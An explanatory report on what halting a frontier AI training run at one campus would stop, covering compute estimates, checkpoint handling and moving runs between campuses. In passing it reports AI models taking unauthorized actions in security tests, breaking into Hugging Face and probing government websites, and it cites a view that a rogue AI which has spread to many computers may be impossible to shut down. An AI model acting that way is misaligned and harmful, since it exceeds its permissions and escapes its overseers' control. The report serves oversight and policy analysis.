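# What Halting a Frontier AI Training Run at One Site Would and Would Not Stop

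## What a training run consists of and what can be halted

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model. During training, the model predicts text or attempts tasks, and software measures how well it did and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is among the most capable at the time. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, usually on one campus. A campus is a data-center site of one or more buildings with its own power supply.

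In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their training after their models took unauthorized actions during security tests and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic for several, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). A government could also order a halt, and the natural target would be the campus where the largest run is under way. The effect of that order would depend on what the campus was computing at the time, because a model requires quite different kinds of computation at different stages.

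### From pretraining to public service

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. After every batch, the machines calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results and all switch to the same updated model. Developers prefer to keep all the machines in one building because of this constant exchange, as Parshall explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). They can spread the machines across several buildings with some extra engineering work. Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

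Frontier runs last from weeks to many months, and they have been getting longer. In a separate analysis of 38 large models, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that the longest sensible run is roughly nine months, a length frontier runs would reach around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

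Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions well. It also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's full state from which the run can resume. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment and the optimizer state, a set of extra numbers kept for each weight. The run needs the optimizer state to resume smoothly, but the weights are enough to use the model. A run that stops two-thirds of the way through has therefore already produced a working, though less capable, model.

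Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a useful one. In some of it, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running a trained model to produce outputs, such as these attempts, is called inference, so reinforcement learning combines inference and training. It can also give a model access to tools and networks while its behavior is still changing.

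*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small model of that name, puts pretraining at about 235,000 chip-hours over 23 days on up to 512 chips. An intermediate stage took 12,000 chip-hours over seven days on 64 chips. Post-training took about 4,000 chip-hours, or 1.6 percent of the total, over some ten days on 64 chips or fewer. These percentages don't transfer to frontier models, where reinforcement learning is a far bigger undertaking. But at the frontier, too, post-training can add a lot to a model for a small part of the computation, and it doesn't need the whole campus. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are largely independent of one another, so a developer can generate them in several places. Each round produces a new set of weights, which is a derived model, meaning one made by further training another model or by copying its behavior.

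Testing takes place during training and continues after it. Testers give the model problems and watch what it does over days or weeks, using any set of chips large enough to hold a copy. Testing doesn't change the weights and leaves behind only scores and logs. It can still cause harm, though, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model for its own work, often before public release. Engineers and automated agents use it to write code, run experiments and prepare data. This use has no natural end and can run at any site with a copy of the weights. Its outputs matter more than those of testing, because the code and research results go into the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks both internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning as the company's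 highest-risk workloads, because they can combine a capable model with tools and sensitive systems.

Serving the model to the public is also inference, run for customers. It continues for months or years, typically from many data centers at once, each with its own copy of the weights. Other developers can train derived models on the outputs.

In practice these stages overlap. A developer may be serving one version of a model, testing a second and training a third, all from the same base. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with the large pretraining run, and count everything the same developer later does to it as part of the same model. This suits a regulator who wants continuous duties, but it is awkward for someone ordering a halt, because "the model" then refers to several sets of weights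 in different places.

### How much computation, and how many days

Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining there is a good rule of thumb, which the European Commission uses as well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

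Training takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token. About two are used when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the software works out the corrections. Inference needs only the first two, so processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it.

For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 5,000 times the total for EngGPT2.

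To turn that into days, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and by the share of that speed they reach in practice. The Commission's worked example assumes 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and 50 percent utilisation. On those figures 100,000 H100s perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 70 days

Twice as many chips would finish the run in 35 days if utilisation stayed the same. At 40 percent utilisation, the original 100,000 chips would need 88 days. Parshall's figures imply that each H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this campus would draw about 160 megawatts.

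These numbers are rough. The rule applies to models that use every weight for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights each time, and for those, only the weights in use should be counted. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts take extra compute. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. Still, the arithmetic is good enough to show that each day the imaginary campus stands idle withholds about 1.4 percent of the run's total compute. Under European rules, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and this run would pass that mark on its third day.

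### Four things that "halt" can name

A halt stops an activity that is under way, while a delay postpones one that has not begun. The press often confuses the two. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. This was a delay, because no run stopped, and customers kept every existing model. People use "halt" for at least four different ways of stopping an activity that is under way.

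The bluntest way to halt a training run is to cut power to the site. This ends every computation there, including training, safety tests and answers to customers, and the chips are unusable until the power returns. Other sites are unaffected. Cutting power may be the right choice in an emergency. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down a rogue AI system in a data center is fairly easy as long as it has not spread to other machines. They doubt that anyone could shut it down if it has reached large numbers of personal computers.

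Stopping one job is much narrower. A job is a single program running on an assigned set of chips, and a large pretraining run is one very big job. End it and the chips are free for something else within the hour, including inference or another training run. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. (Strictly that was a delay too, since the run was only planned.)

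A halt on all work on one model applies at every site where that work happens. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a pause in the development of Astra, which OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The pause was never total, and eleven days later OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations already met its new security requirements, while a significant number of workloads were still waiting. Anyone ordering this kind of halt also has to say whether it covers earlier checkpoints and derived models, or the work may continue under another name.

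In its widest sense, halting means stopping all of a developer's frontier work. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It was the company's second such halt in three months, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Even a pause in training leaves a lot of frontier work untouched, because developers spend much of their computation on experiments that never become a product. When Epoch AI studied the accounts of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to count spending on final training runs separately from total spending on research and development computing. A company can therefore stop a training run and continue the research that would improve the next one.

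OpenAI's two-week pause in August fits none of the four very well. It stopped one stage, reinforcement learning, on all the latest models that the company meant to deploy. OpenAI described its August halts by kind of work and by model, never by site. A developer can think in those terms because it controls all its clusters. An outside authority at one site sees buildings and a power line, and will have to work out which models and kinds of work they support.

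### Three capacities and the dangers they answer

A halt by stage is closer to how Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide the problem. They distinguish three capacities that an authority might need, each to address a different danger: restricting training, post-training and inference. By training they mainly mean the large runs that a limit on compute would catch.

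If the worry is a more capable model that does not yet exist, the authority needs to restrict training, particularly pretraining. A halt at one large campus can do the most here, provided that pretraining still improves models, which it seems to. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses measurements OpenAI published of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, predict code they have not seen. The measurements show no plateau. Better prediction does not necessarily mean greater danger, but a developer who cannot pretrain loses a real way to improve its models.

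If the concern is instead that a developer is making an existing model more capable, the authority has to restrict post-training, because the base model is already saved. Post-training can take far fewer chips than pretraining and does not have to happen at the site where the model was pretrained.

When an existing model does harm or someone misuses it, the appropriate response is to restrict inference. Barnett and colleagues write that once dangerous systems exist, measures aimed at training matter less and governance has to turn to how people run them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first paused inference in its research clusters for any frontier run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, before it said anything about slowing the growth of its models. The problem was what a model was doing, which stopping a pretraining run somewhere else would not have interrupted.

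An authority that halts pretraining because it fears the next model may also have to restrict the current one, since the current model can help build the next. Barnett and colleagues list uncontrolled automated AI research of this kind among the reasons to restrict inference. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a small restriction on such research, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future models. The wait limits internal deployment but does not stop any training run.

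Before choosing a campus, a job or a date, whoever drafts the order needs to decide which of these dangers the halt should stop.

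## Stopping the job and deciding what happens to its checkpoints

Suppose the authority orders the developer to stop a large pretraining job because it fears a more capable model that does not yet exist. Stopping the job is easy, since such jobs often stop by accident. But developers have spent years learning to restart them quickly while losing almost no progress. They could use the same methods to resume a job after an ordered stop, so what happens to the saved checkpoints matters more than the stop itself.

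### Why large runs stop so often

Because the chips in a large run process each batch in step, one failed chip can stop thousands of working ones. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of such interruptions. Meta counted 466 over 54 days of pretraining its largest model (405 billion parameters) on up to 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes of settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and roughly 78 percent of those had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Software handled the rest, and the run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

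Runs on more chips fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. A full restart takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. To reduce the lost time, they divided the run into replicas, groups of 8,192 chips that each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different data. When they killed one of 12 replicas in a test on about 98,000 chips, the run stalled for about three minutes and then continued on the other 11.

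An order that covers only part of a campus may therefore slow a run without stopping it. The 12 replicas occupied four buildings. If each building held three, cutting off one would leave nine replicas, which could in principle carry on at three-quarters of the original speed.

Automatic restarts can also undo a halt. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the company Lablup analyzed the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 chips. The software there typically tried to restart the job about 11 minutes after a failure. Only a third of these retry sequences succeeded, but that was still much better than restarting by hand. If an operator kills the training processes but leaves such software on, it will try to restart the job as it would after any other failure. To stop the job properly, the operator has to cancel it in the scheduler, the program that assigns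 chips to jobs, and disable automatic recovery.

Engineers also restart runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 chips that ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days, partly because of faults and partly because people kept changing the training code. In tests on 16,384 chips, ByteDance's system took 65 seconds to resume a job after a code change, compared with 768 seconds when the whole job was sent back to the queue.

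### Where the saved copies are

Recent systems keep checkpoints in several places that differ in speed and durability. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses three: the memory of the machine doing the training, the memory of a neighboring machine, and remote storage. Memory is fast but loses its contents when the power is cut. The system was designed for accidents, but these correspond to ways of halting a run. Ending the job resembles a software crash, and cutting the power resembles an outage that takes out every machine at once. The recovery times below come from tests with 20-billion-parameter models on 16 chips, and a frontier run would take longer to recover.

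| Location of the copy | After the job ends | After a campus power cut | Recovery time when this was the fastest surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine's memory | Remains | Lost | 9–10 seconds |
| Neighboring machine's memory | Remains | Lost | 18 seconds |
| Remote storage | Remains | Remains | 24–26 seconds |

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program on each machine owns the memory that holds the working weights. The weights therefore stay on the chips when the training process dies, and a replacement process can use them there. In a test on 64 chips, a strong existing system took 88 seconds to recover, including 53 seconds redoing lost work. Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best rival systems. Someone enforcing a halt could therefore find that a job has ended but its latest weights are still in memory, ready for use. Restarting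 or powering down the machines clears those weights from memory but does not affect the copies in storage.

Developers also move those copies. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that ByteDance's storage system shifts older checkpoints from fast drives to slower, cheaper ones. *Compass* (2024) describes a South-east Asian model whose developers sent each checkpoint, about 100 gigabytes, to a remote repository and then deleted the local files. They could resume training from any of these checkpoints, but an inspector who searched only the training machines would have found very few of them.

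Losing the training machine matters little if its checkpoints have already been copied elsewhere, as a smaller project shows. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the developers rented one machine with eight chips, and a program on a different computer fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours. When the run ended, the final checkpoint reached that computer at 07:48, and by 07:51 the rented machine had permanently shut itself down.

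### How much work a sudden halt destroys

Work done since the last usable save disappears when a job stops. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save may make the chips pause. Engineers have used a formula for the best compromise since J. W. Young published it in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let F be the average time between failures, S the time training pauses for a save, T the interval between saves and R the time needed to reload. Then, for each failure:

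lost time ≈ (F ÷ T) × S + T ÷ 2 + R

The first term is the time spent on saving, since F ÷ T saves take place between one failure and the next. The second is the work lost, because on average a failure comes halfway between two saves. A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second, and R stays the same. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives Young's formula:

best interval ≈ √(2 × S × F)

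If saving a checkpoint pauses training for 10 seconds and failures come every three hours (10,800 seconds), as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 10 × 10,800) ≈ 465 seconds, or just under eight minutes. A halt at a random moment would then destroy about four minutes of work on average and eight at worst. In the hypothetical 70-day run on 100,000 chips, eight minutes is less than one ten-thousandth of the run.

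The formula counts only the pause, and engineers have become very good at copying the data in the background while training continues. Wan and colleagues cut the pause to 0.02 seconds on 16,384 chips. With that pause and the same failure rate, the formula gives an interval of 21 seconds, roughly one training step in a very large run, and Wan and colleagues do save at every step. But they keep these copies in the machines' memory, so a power cut would erase them and send the run back to its last save in storage.

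How far back the last checkpoint is depends on the developer. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's training cluster, gives a typical interval of five minutes between checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues save to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds a step. In the main phase of the Solar Open run, the interval was about two hours and 13 minutes, three times what Young's formula recommends. That run lost just under an hour of training, on average, at each of its 23 abnormal stops. Even a halt just before the next checkpoint would lose only about 0.13 percent of the 70-day run's work.

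The developer may also have to restart from a checkpoint older than the newest one. Saxena and colleagues point out that an error can corrupt a checkpoint while it is being saved, or go unnoticed until after several saves, so a prudent operator always keeps more than one. An authority can therefore assume that older usable checkpoints exist.

### What a checkpoint contains and how big it is

A checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state, the run's position in the training data and, as *MoFa* (2025) notes, the seeds of the random number generators. The position and seeds are tiny compared with the optimizer state.

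Most developers train with an optimizer called Adam, or a close relative. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages: one of the recent gradients (the corrections calculated from each batch) and one of their squares. It uses them to decide how far to move the weight. The chips do most of their calculations with rough, two-byte versions of the weights, but very small corrections would vanish in the rounding, so the run also keeps a precise four-byte copy. For one trillion parameters:

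- working weights, at two bytes each: 2 TB
- full-precision copy, at four bytes each: 4 TB
- Adam's two averages, at four bytes each: 8 TB

The total is 14 TB, of which only the first 2 TB are needed to use the model. Measurements agree well with this. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer data, including the higher-precision copy of the weights, for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each Solar Open checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, or a little under 13 bytes per parameter.

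Fourteen terabytes fits on one large hard drive, and two terabytes fits on a pocket-sized one. The number of checkpoints varies much more than their size. During 55 days of the Solar Open run, the software saved 523 checkpoints. The storage system gained about 510 TB, enough for about 390 of them, so most were probably still there at the end. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers saved 360 checkpoints. That many checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would fill about 5,000 TB. TierCheck, by contrast, deletes old checkpoints once a newer one is safely in remote storage. Whoever writes the order has to ask the developer whether its system keeps old checkpoints or deletes them.

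### What an unfinished model is worth

While Agaram was still training, its developers converted intermediate checkpoints to a standard format and tested them. At step 8,000, they compared the converted model with the version inside the training software. The two versions' next-token scores were nearly identical, and the top-ranked token was the same at every position. Conversion is a routine file operation that needs no further training.

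How much worse is the unfinished model? Scaling laws give a rough idea. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

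Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, the unpredictability of text itself. For the hypothetical model, with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens planned, the formula gives:

| Share of the training data used | Predicted loss | Share of the improvement since the 1 percent mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.941 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.797 | 92% |
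| 80% | 1.788 | 98% |
| 100% | 1.784 | 100% |

This is only an illustration. DeepMind fitted the formula to far smaller models trained on older data with older methods, and a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in what a model can do. But it is dependably true that the early part of a run brings most of the improvement and that each further stretch of the same length brings less. Halting a run halfway through its computation therefore prevents much less than half of the improvement.

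A checkpoint from a run stopped halfway is somewhat worse than the table suggests, because the formula describes completed runs, in which the developer has lowered the learning rate towards the end. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. A high rate speeds up learning but leaves the weights jittering around good values. Lowering it lets the weights settle, and the loss drops. In the Llama 3 run, Meta raised the learning rate over the first 8,000 steps, scheduled a slow decline to a hundredth of the peak over 1.2 million steps, and brought it to zero in a final phase called annealing.

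The developer can make up for that with fairly little compute by resuming from the checkpoint and lowering the learning rate to zero ahead of schedule. If this takes 5 percent of the planned tokens (an assumption, since the right length varies), the hypothetical campus needs three and a half days. A tenth of its chips would need 35 days, and these could be at another site that has a copy of the checkpoint. An order that lets the developer "wind down" the run could allow this, so it should define lowering the learning rate as training.

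A set of checkpoints can yield a better model than the newest one alone, even without further training. Meta produced its final model by averaging checkpoints from the annealing phase, and Maurya and colleagues mention merging states from different points of a run as a way to reach a good model faster. Averaging may capture part of the improvement that a proper learning-rate decay would bring, and it doesn't need a training cluster because it is simple arithmetic on saved files.

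A halt still denies the developer the rest of the planned training, and Meta left some of the most useful material until late in the run. It added newer web pages and extra mathematics, favored very high-quality data during annealing, and spent about 800 billion tokens near the end teaching the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, up from 8,000. If another developer follows a similar plan, its model at the 80 percent mark may predict ordinary text almost as well as the finished model would, but lack some of these abilities. A moderate amount of later training can add them, however.

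### Stop at once, or save first?

An immediate stop is simple to order and check, and it leaves no time for other actions disguised as part of an orderly shutdown. If the model is acting in the world during training, as it can during reinforcement learning with tools, seconds may matter, and the stop should not wait for a file to finish copying.

In ordinary pretraining the model only predicts text, and the danger is what it may become, so waiting briefly for a final save adds almost no risk. The wait produces one complete checkpoint whose time and contents everybody can agree on, and the developer avoids losing a few minutes or hours of work. It also gives the site time to warn the grid operator. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips start or stop together, the power draw can change by tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid". The hypothetical campus draws about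 160 megawatts.

For pretraining, the better default is to order an immediate save and then stop the job, with a short deadline for the save. Waiting for the next scheduled save could take more than three hours in a run like Solar Open, where the interval between saves rose to 199 minutes during one phase. A forced save on that cluster would have taken about half a minute. Ten minutes is a generous limit for a working system. If the save hasn't finished by then, the operator should stop the job anyway and rely on the previous checkpoint.

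### Keep, seal or delete?

**Keeping** the checkpoints where they are lets the run resume within minutes. Solar Open took 33 minutes on average to load its data and resume training, and Salpekar and colleagues' full restart on nearly 100,000 chips took up to ten minutes. This suits an authority if the alarm may turn out to be false or the halt is to last only a few days. But then only the developer's obedience and somebody watching the chips prevent the run from continuing. The developer can also go on using the unfinished model unless the order forbids it.

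**Deleting** the checkpoints causes the longest delay of anything an authority can do with them. If the run was halfway through, repeating the lost work on the same campus would take 35 days, or probably somewhat less, because the developer would still have the code, the data and the lessons of the first attempt. The developer would also lose 84 million chip-hours, worth about $170 million at an assumed $2 each. A developer facing that loss has a strong reason to hide a copy and will fight the order harder in court.

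Deletion also destroys evidence. To find out when a dangerous ability appeared, or whether the developer knew about it, investigators need checkpoints from several points in the run. Maurya and colleagues say checkpoints can be used to investigate undesirable training trajectories and to explain how a model evolved. Safety researchers would want the same checkpoints, since they would particularly like to study a run alarming enough for a government to halt. They cannot recreate such a run without repeating the dangerous training.

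**Sealing** is a compromise. The developer and the authority first record a hash of each chosen checkpoint file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The developer then encrypts the files, and each party holds part of the key, so neither can open them alone. Next, the developer erases the unencrypted originals and every other copy. Reversing the halt requires both parties to agree and takes some hours of decrypting and copying. Until then, sealing prevents the developer from continuing the run as effectively as deleting the files would, provided that no other copy exists.

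Deletion, like sealing, fails if someone has kept a backup, and nobody can prove that the last copy of a file is gone. Deletion therefore adds less safety than it seems to, and only sealing leaves the authority with a copy to compare a suspicious model against. Deletion is safer when the authority doubts that the seal will hold, for instance because thieves or a hostile government may get at the files, or because a later official may hand over the key. That may be reason enough to delete a model that could do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands.

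In most other cases, it is better to seal some checkpoints and delete the rest. The authority doesn't need 360 checkpoints, since twenty spread evenly over the run would show how the model developed. Their weights would take up 40 TB, and the optimizer state for the last one would add 12 TB. Destroying all the optimizer state and letting the developer keep the weights would do little good, even though it would remove six-sevenths of the data. The developer could still run the model, and could restart training from the weights with a fresh optimizer, though training would go less smoothly at first while Adam rebuilt its averages.

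### Signs that a checkpoint has escaped

A missed checkpoint can preserve most of a run's progress even if it is several days old. Suppose a run stops on day 60 and the authority seals every checkpoint it knows of, but a copy from day 55 is still on a backup drive. The developer could recover the lost progress with five days of training. If it only wants a usable model, it would need little or none of that training.

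Storage traffic records are a good place to look for missing checkpoints. The Lablup analysts found the 523 saves by looking for bursts of writing to the storage system, without using a list of checkpoints. An inspector can do the same and compare the count with the developer's inventory and deletion log. Any burst that matches neither a file nor a recorded deletion needs an explanation, as does any large transfer out of the storage system.

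The same records also show a restart. When a Solar Open session began, the cluster read from storage at up to 230 gigabytes a second and finished loading in about 25 minutes. After that it read almost nothing and wrote a checkpoint every couple of hours. If a supposedly halted cluster shows that pattern, it is very probably training again. The training logs can then show which checkpoint it started from. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps after changing their code, to check that the run produces exactly the same losses a second time. If someone secretly restarted a run from an older checkpoint, with the data in the same order, it would likewise repeat a stretch of losses from the earlier logs.

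Many stray copies will have innocent origins. Agaram's developers had a program that automatically fetched the newest checkpoint every two hours, and a large company may have several such programs, set up by different teams for different reasons. The order should therefore require a list of every automatic process that copies checkpoints, along with the list of checkpoints. The developer should switch those processes off before it makes the final save.

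## Keeping the run from continuing at other campuses

Sealing the checkpoints works only if no other copy exists, and the authority can't be certain of that. It therefore has to consider the developer's other campuses, where the run could resume from a surviving copy. How soon it could resume depends on whether the run took place only at the halted campus, across several campuses that updated the model in step, or across several that trained mostly on their own and combined their results as they went.

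### Restarting on another campus

A halt halfway through the hypothetical trillion-parameter run on 100,000 H100 chips would leave 35 days of training. To resume at another site, the developer would need a checkpoint, the training data, the code, enough available chips, and software that runs well on those chips.

The checkpoint is easy to move. A connection of 400 gigabits a second would carry its 14 TB in

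14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits a second) = 280 seconds,

which is less than five minutes. At 5 gigabits a second it would take about six hours. Often nobody has to move anything, because a program has already copied the checkpoint to another site.

The data are bulkier but no real obstacle. At four bytes a token, 50 trillion tokens fill 200 TB, which the fast connection would carry in a little over an hour. Even a slow link could deliver the text as needed, since the run uses only about 0.7 trillion tokens, or 2.9 TB, a day. The code is tiny by comparison, and the engineers who maintain it can log in from anywhere.

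Chips are harder to find. The 14 TB would fit in the memory of 175 H100s, and although training also needs room for intermediate results, a few thousand chips would certainly be enough to continue, so a shortage of chips would slow a restarted run but not prevent it. The second half of the run needs 3.5 million chip-days, which is 350 days on 10,000 H100s, or 14 days on 250,000 if the run can use that many efficiently. A halted run that moved to a bigger campus could therefore finish ahead of schedule.

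The chips also have to share a fast network and be available. Large developers leave few chips idle, so they usually have to interrupt other work, such as experiments, another training run or service to customers. Data-center owners have been making such switches easier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that joins the company's newest AI campuses so that it can reassign chips among pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production. Freeing 100,000 chips at sites like these is mostly a management decision.

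A run is harder to move to a campus with a different type of chip because its software has to be adapted. A checkpoint is only a set of numbers, which any chip can load after some conversion, but engineers tune the programs that do the calculations for one family of chips. Epoch AI notes that Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon uses its Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI rely mainly on Nvidia's. A well-prepared move between two campuses with the same family of chips might take a few hours to a few days, mostly to clear and test machines. A first move to another family would more likely take weeks, because engineers would have to rewrite the fastest parts of the code and check that small differences in rounding did not upset the training. These are rough guesses, and a developer that had rehearsed the move would take less time.

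The real bottleneck, then, is a large block of free chips of the right type on one network.

### Which campuses could take over

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows roughly how large that block has to be. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs (Nvidia's AI chips) at one Texas site of Stargate, its data-center program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run of that size. The GPUs were of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so a campus would need about 250,000 H100-equivalents to take over such a run at full speed.

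Epoch AI estimates the computing power of individual campuses, and by its figures nine had reached that mark in mid-June 2026:

| Campus | H100-equivalents | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 560,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
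| Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Google Pryor (North) | 310,000 | Google | Google |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 280,000 | Not listed | Not listed |

These numbers go out of date quickly. A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 and Abilene at 1,019,000, and the construction schedules in the June data implied 16 campuses above the mark by the end of 2026. A run the size of Astra's would now fill about a quarter of Abilene, so if an order stopped only that job, OpenAI might be able to continue the run elsewhere on the same campus.

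Some developers could move a run more easily than others. If OpenAI lost Abilene, it could easily turn to the two Fairwater campuses it shares with Microsoft. They have the same generation of Nvidia chips, and OpenAI already trains frontier models there with the same networking software. Anthropic would have more trouble moving from New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's chips, to either Colossus campus, which uses Nvidia's. But Amazon was due to expand a second campus for Anthropic, in Madison, to about 510,000 H100-equivalents in September. Meta and Google each had only one campus above the mark in June, although both have many smaller ones.

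The company that uses a campus often does not own it. At Abilene, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, according to Epoch AI. An authority can therefore address the owner as well as the user, since the owner can refuse to run the job or to supply replacement chips. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

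An order to those five would still leave out more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, some of it abroad. Nusajaya is in Malaysia, and a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates was due to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. Chips held by others besides the frontier developers also count. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Most of those other chips are busy, and many are in clusters too small for a frontier run, but a rich developer in a hurry could outbid some of their current users.

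### Synchronous training across linked campuses

The run may already span more than one campus when the order arrives. In ordinary, synchronous training, all the chips exchange results after every batch. Chips at different campuses can do this if the connections between the campuses are fast enough.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centers, and Google later used multiple clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, training across data centers in the same region is much easier than training across campuses in distant states, and public accounts of recent Gemini runs do not give the distances between the machines.

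Microsoft has been the most explicit about training across distant sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network that links the company's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and quotes a manager on "a network of sites" supporting one training job. The company laid or acquired 120,000 miles of fiber for the network. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said training now takes multiples of two data centers' worth of infrastructure. But he said nobody had "really run into that problem yet", because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. The company didn't name a model that had trained across both campuses.

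OpenAI's statements suggest that it has so far kept each training run on one campus. The largest runs whose locations it has disclosed, GPT-5.5 at Abilene and Astra, each used a single site. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes MRC, a network protocol used at Abilene and the Fairwater campuses. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids a broken one within microseconds. The article covers the network inside a cluster and doesn't mention runs that span campuses, although the links for such runs exist.

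If a synchronous run does span campuses, losing one stops the run at all of them at first. OpenAI calls such training a "failure amplifier" because one late transfer can leave GPUs idle across the whole job. Someone enforcing a halt could therefore switch off a campus in Georgia and also stop the run's chips in Wisconsin, at least initially.

Halting one campus may stop the run for only minutes. Each campus would normally hold at least one complete copy of the model, so the remaining campuses have everything they need to continue. Salpekar and colleagues' system, which stalled for about three minutes after losing one of its 12 replicas, would handle the loss of a campus much like any other failure. Google's "elastic" software for its TPUs drops a failed group of chips and rearranges the job to run on the rest. Without such software, the operator restarts the job on the remaining campuses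 from the last checkpoint.

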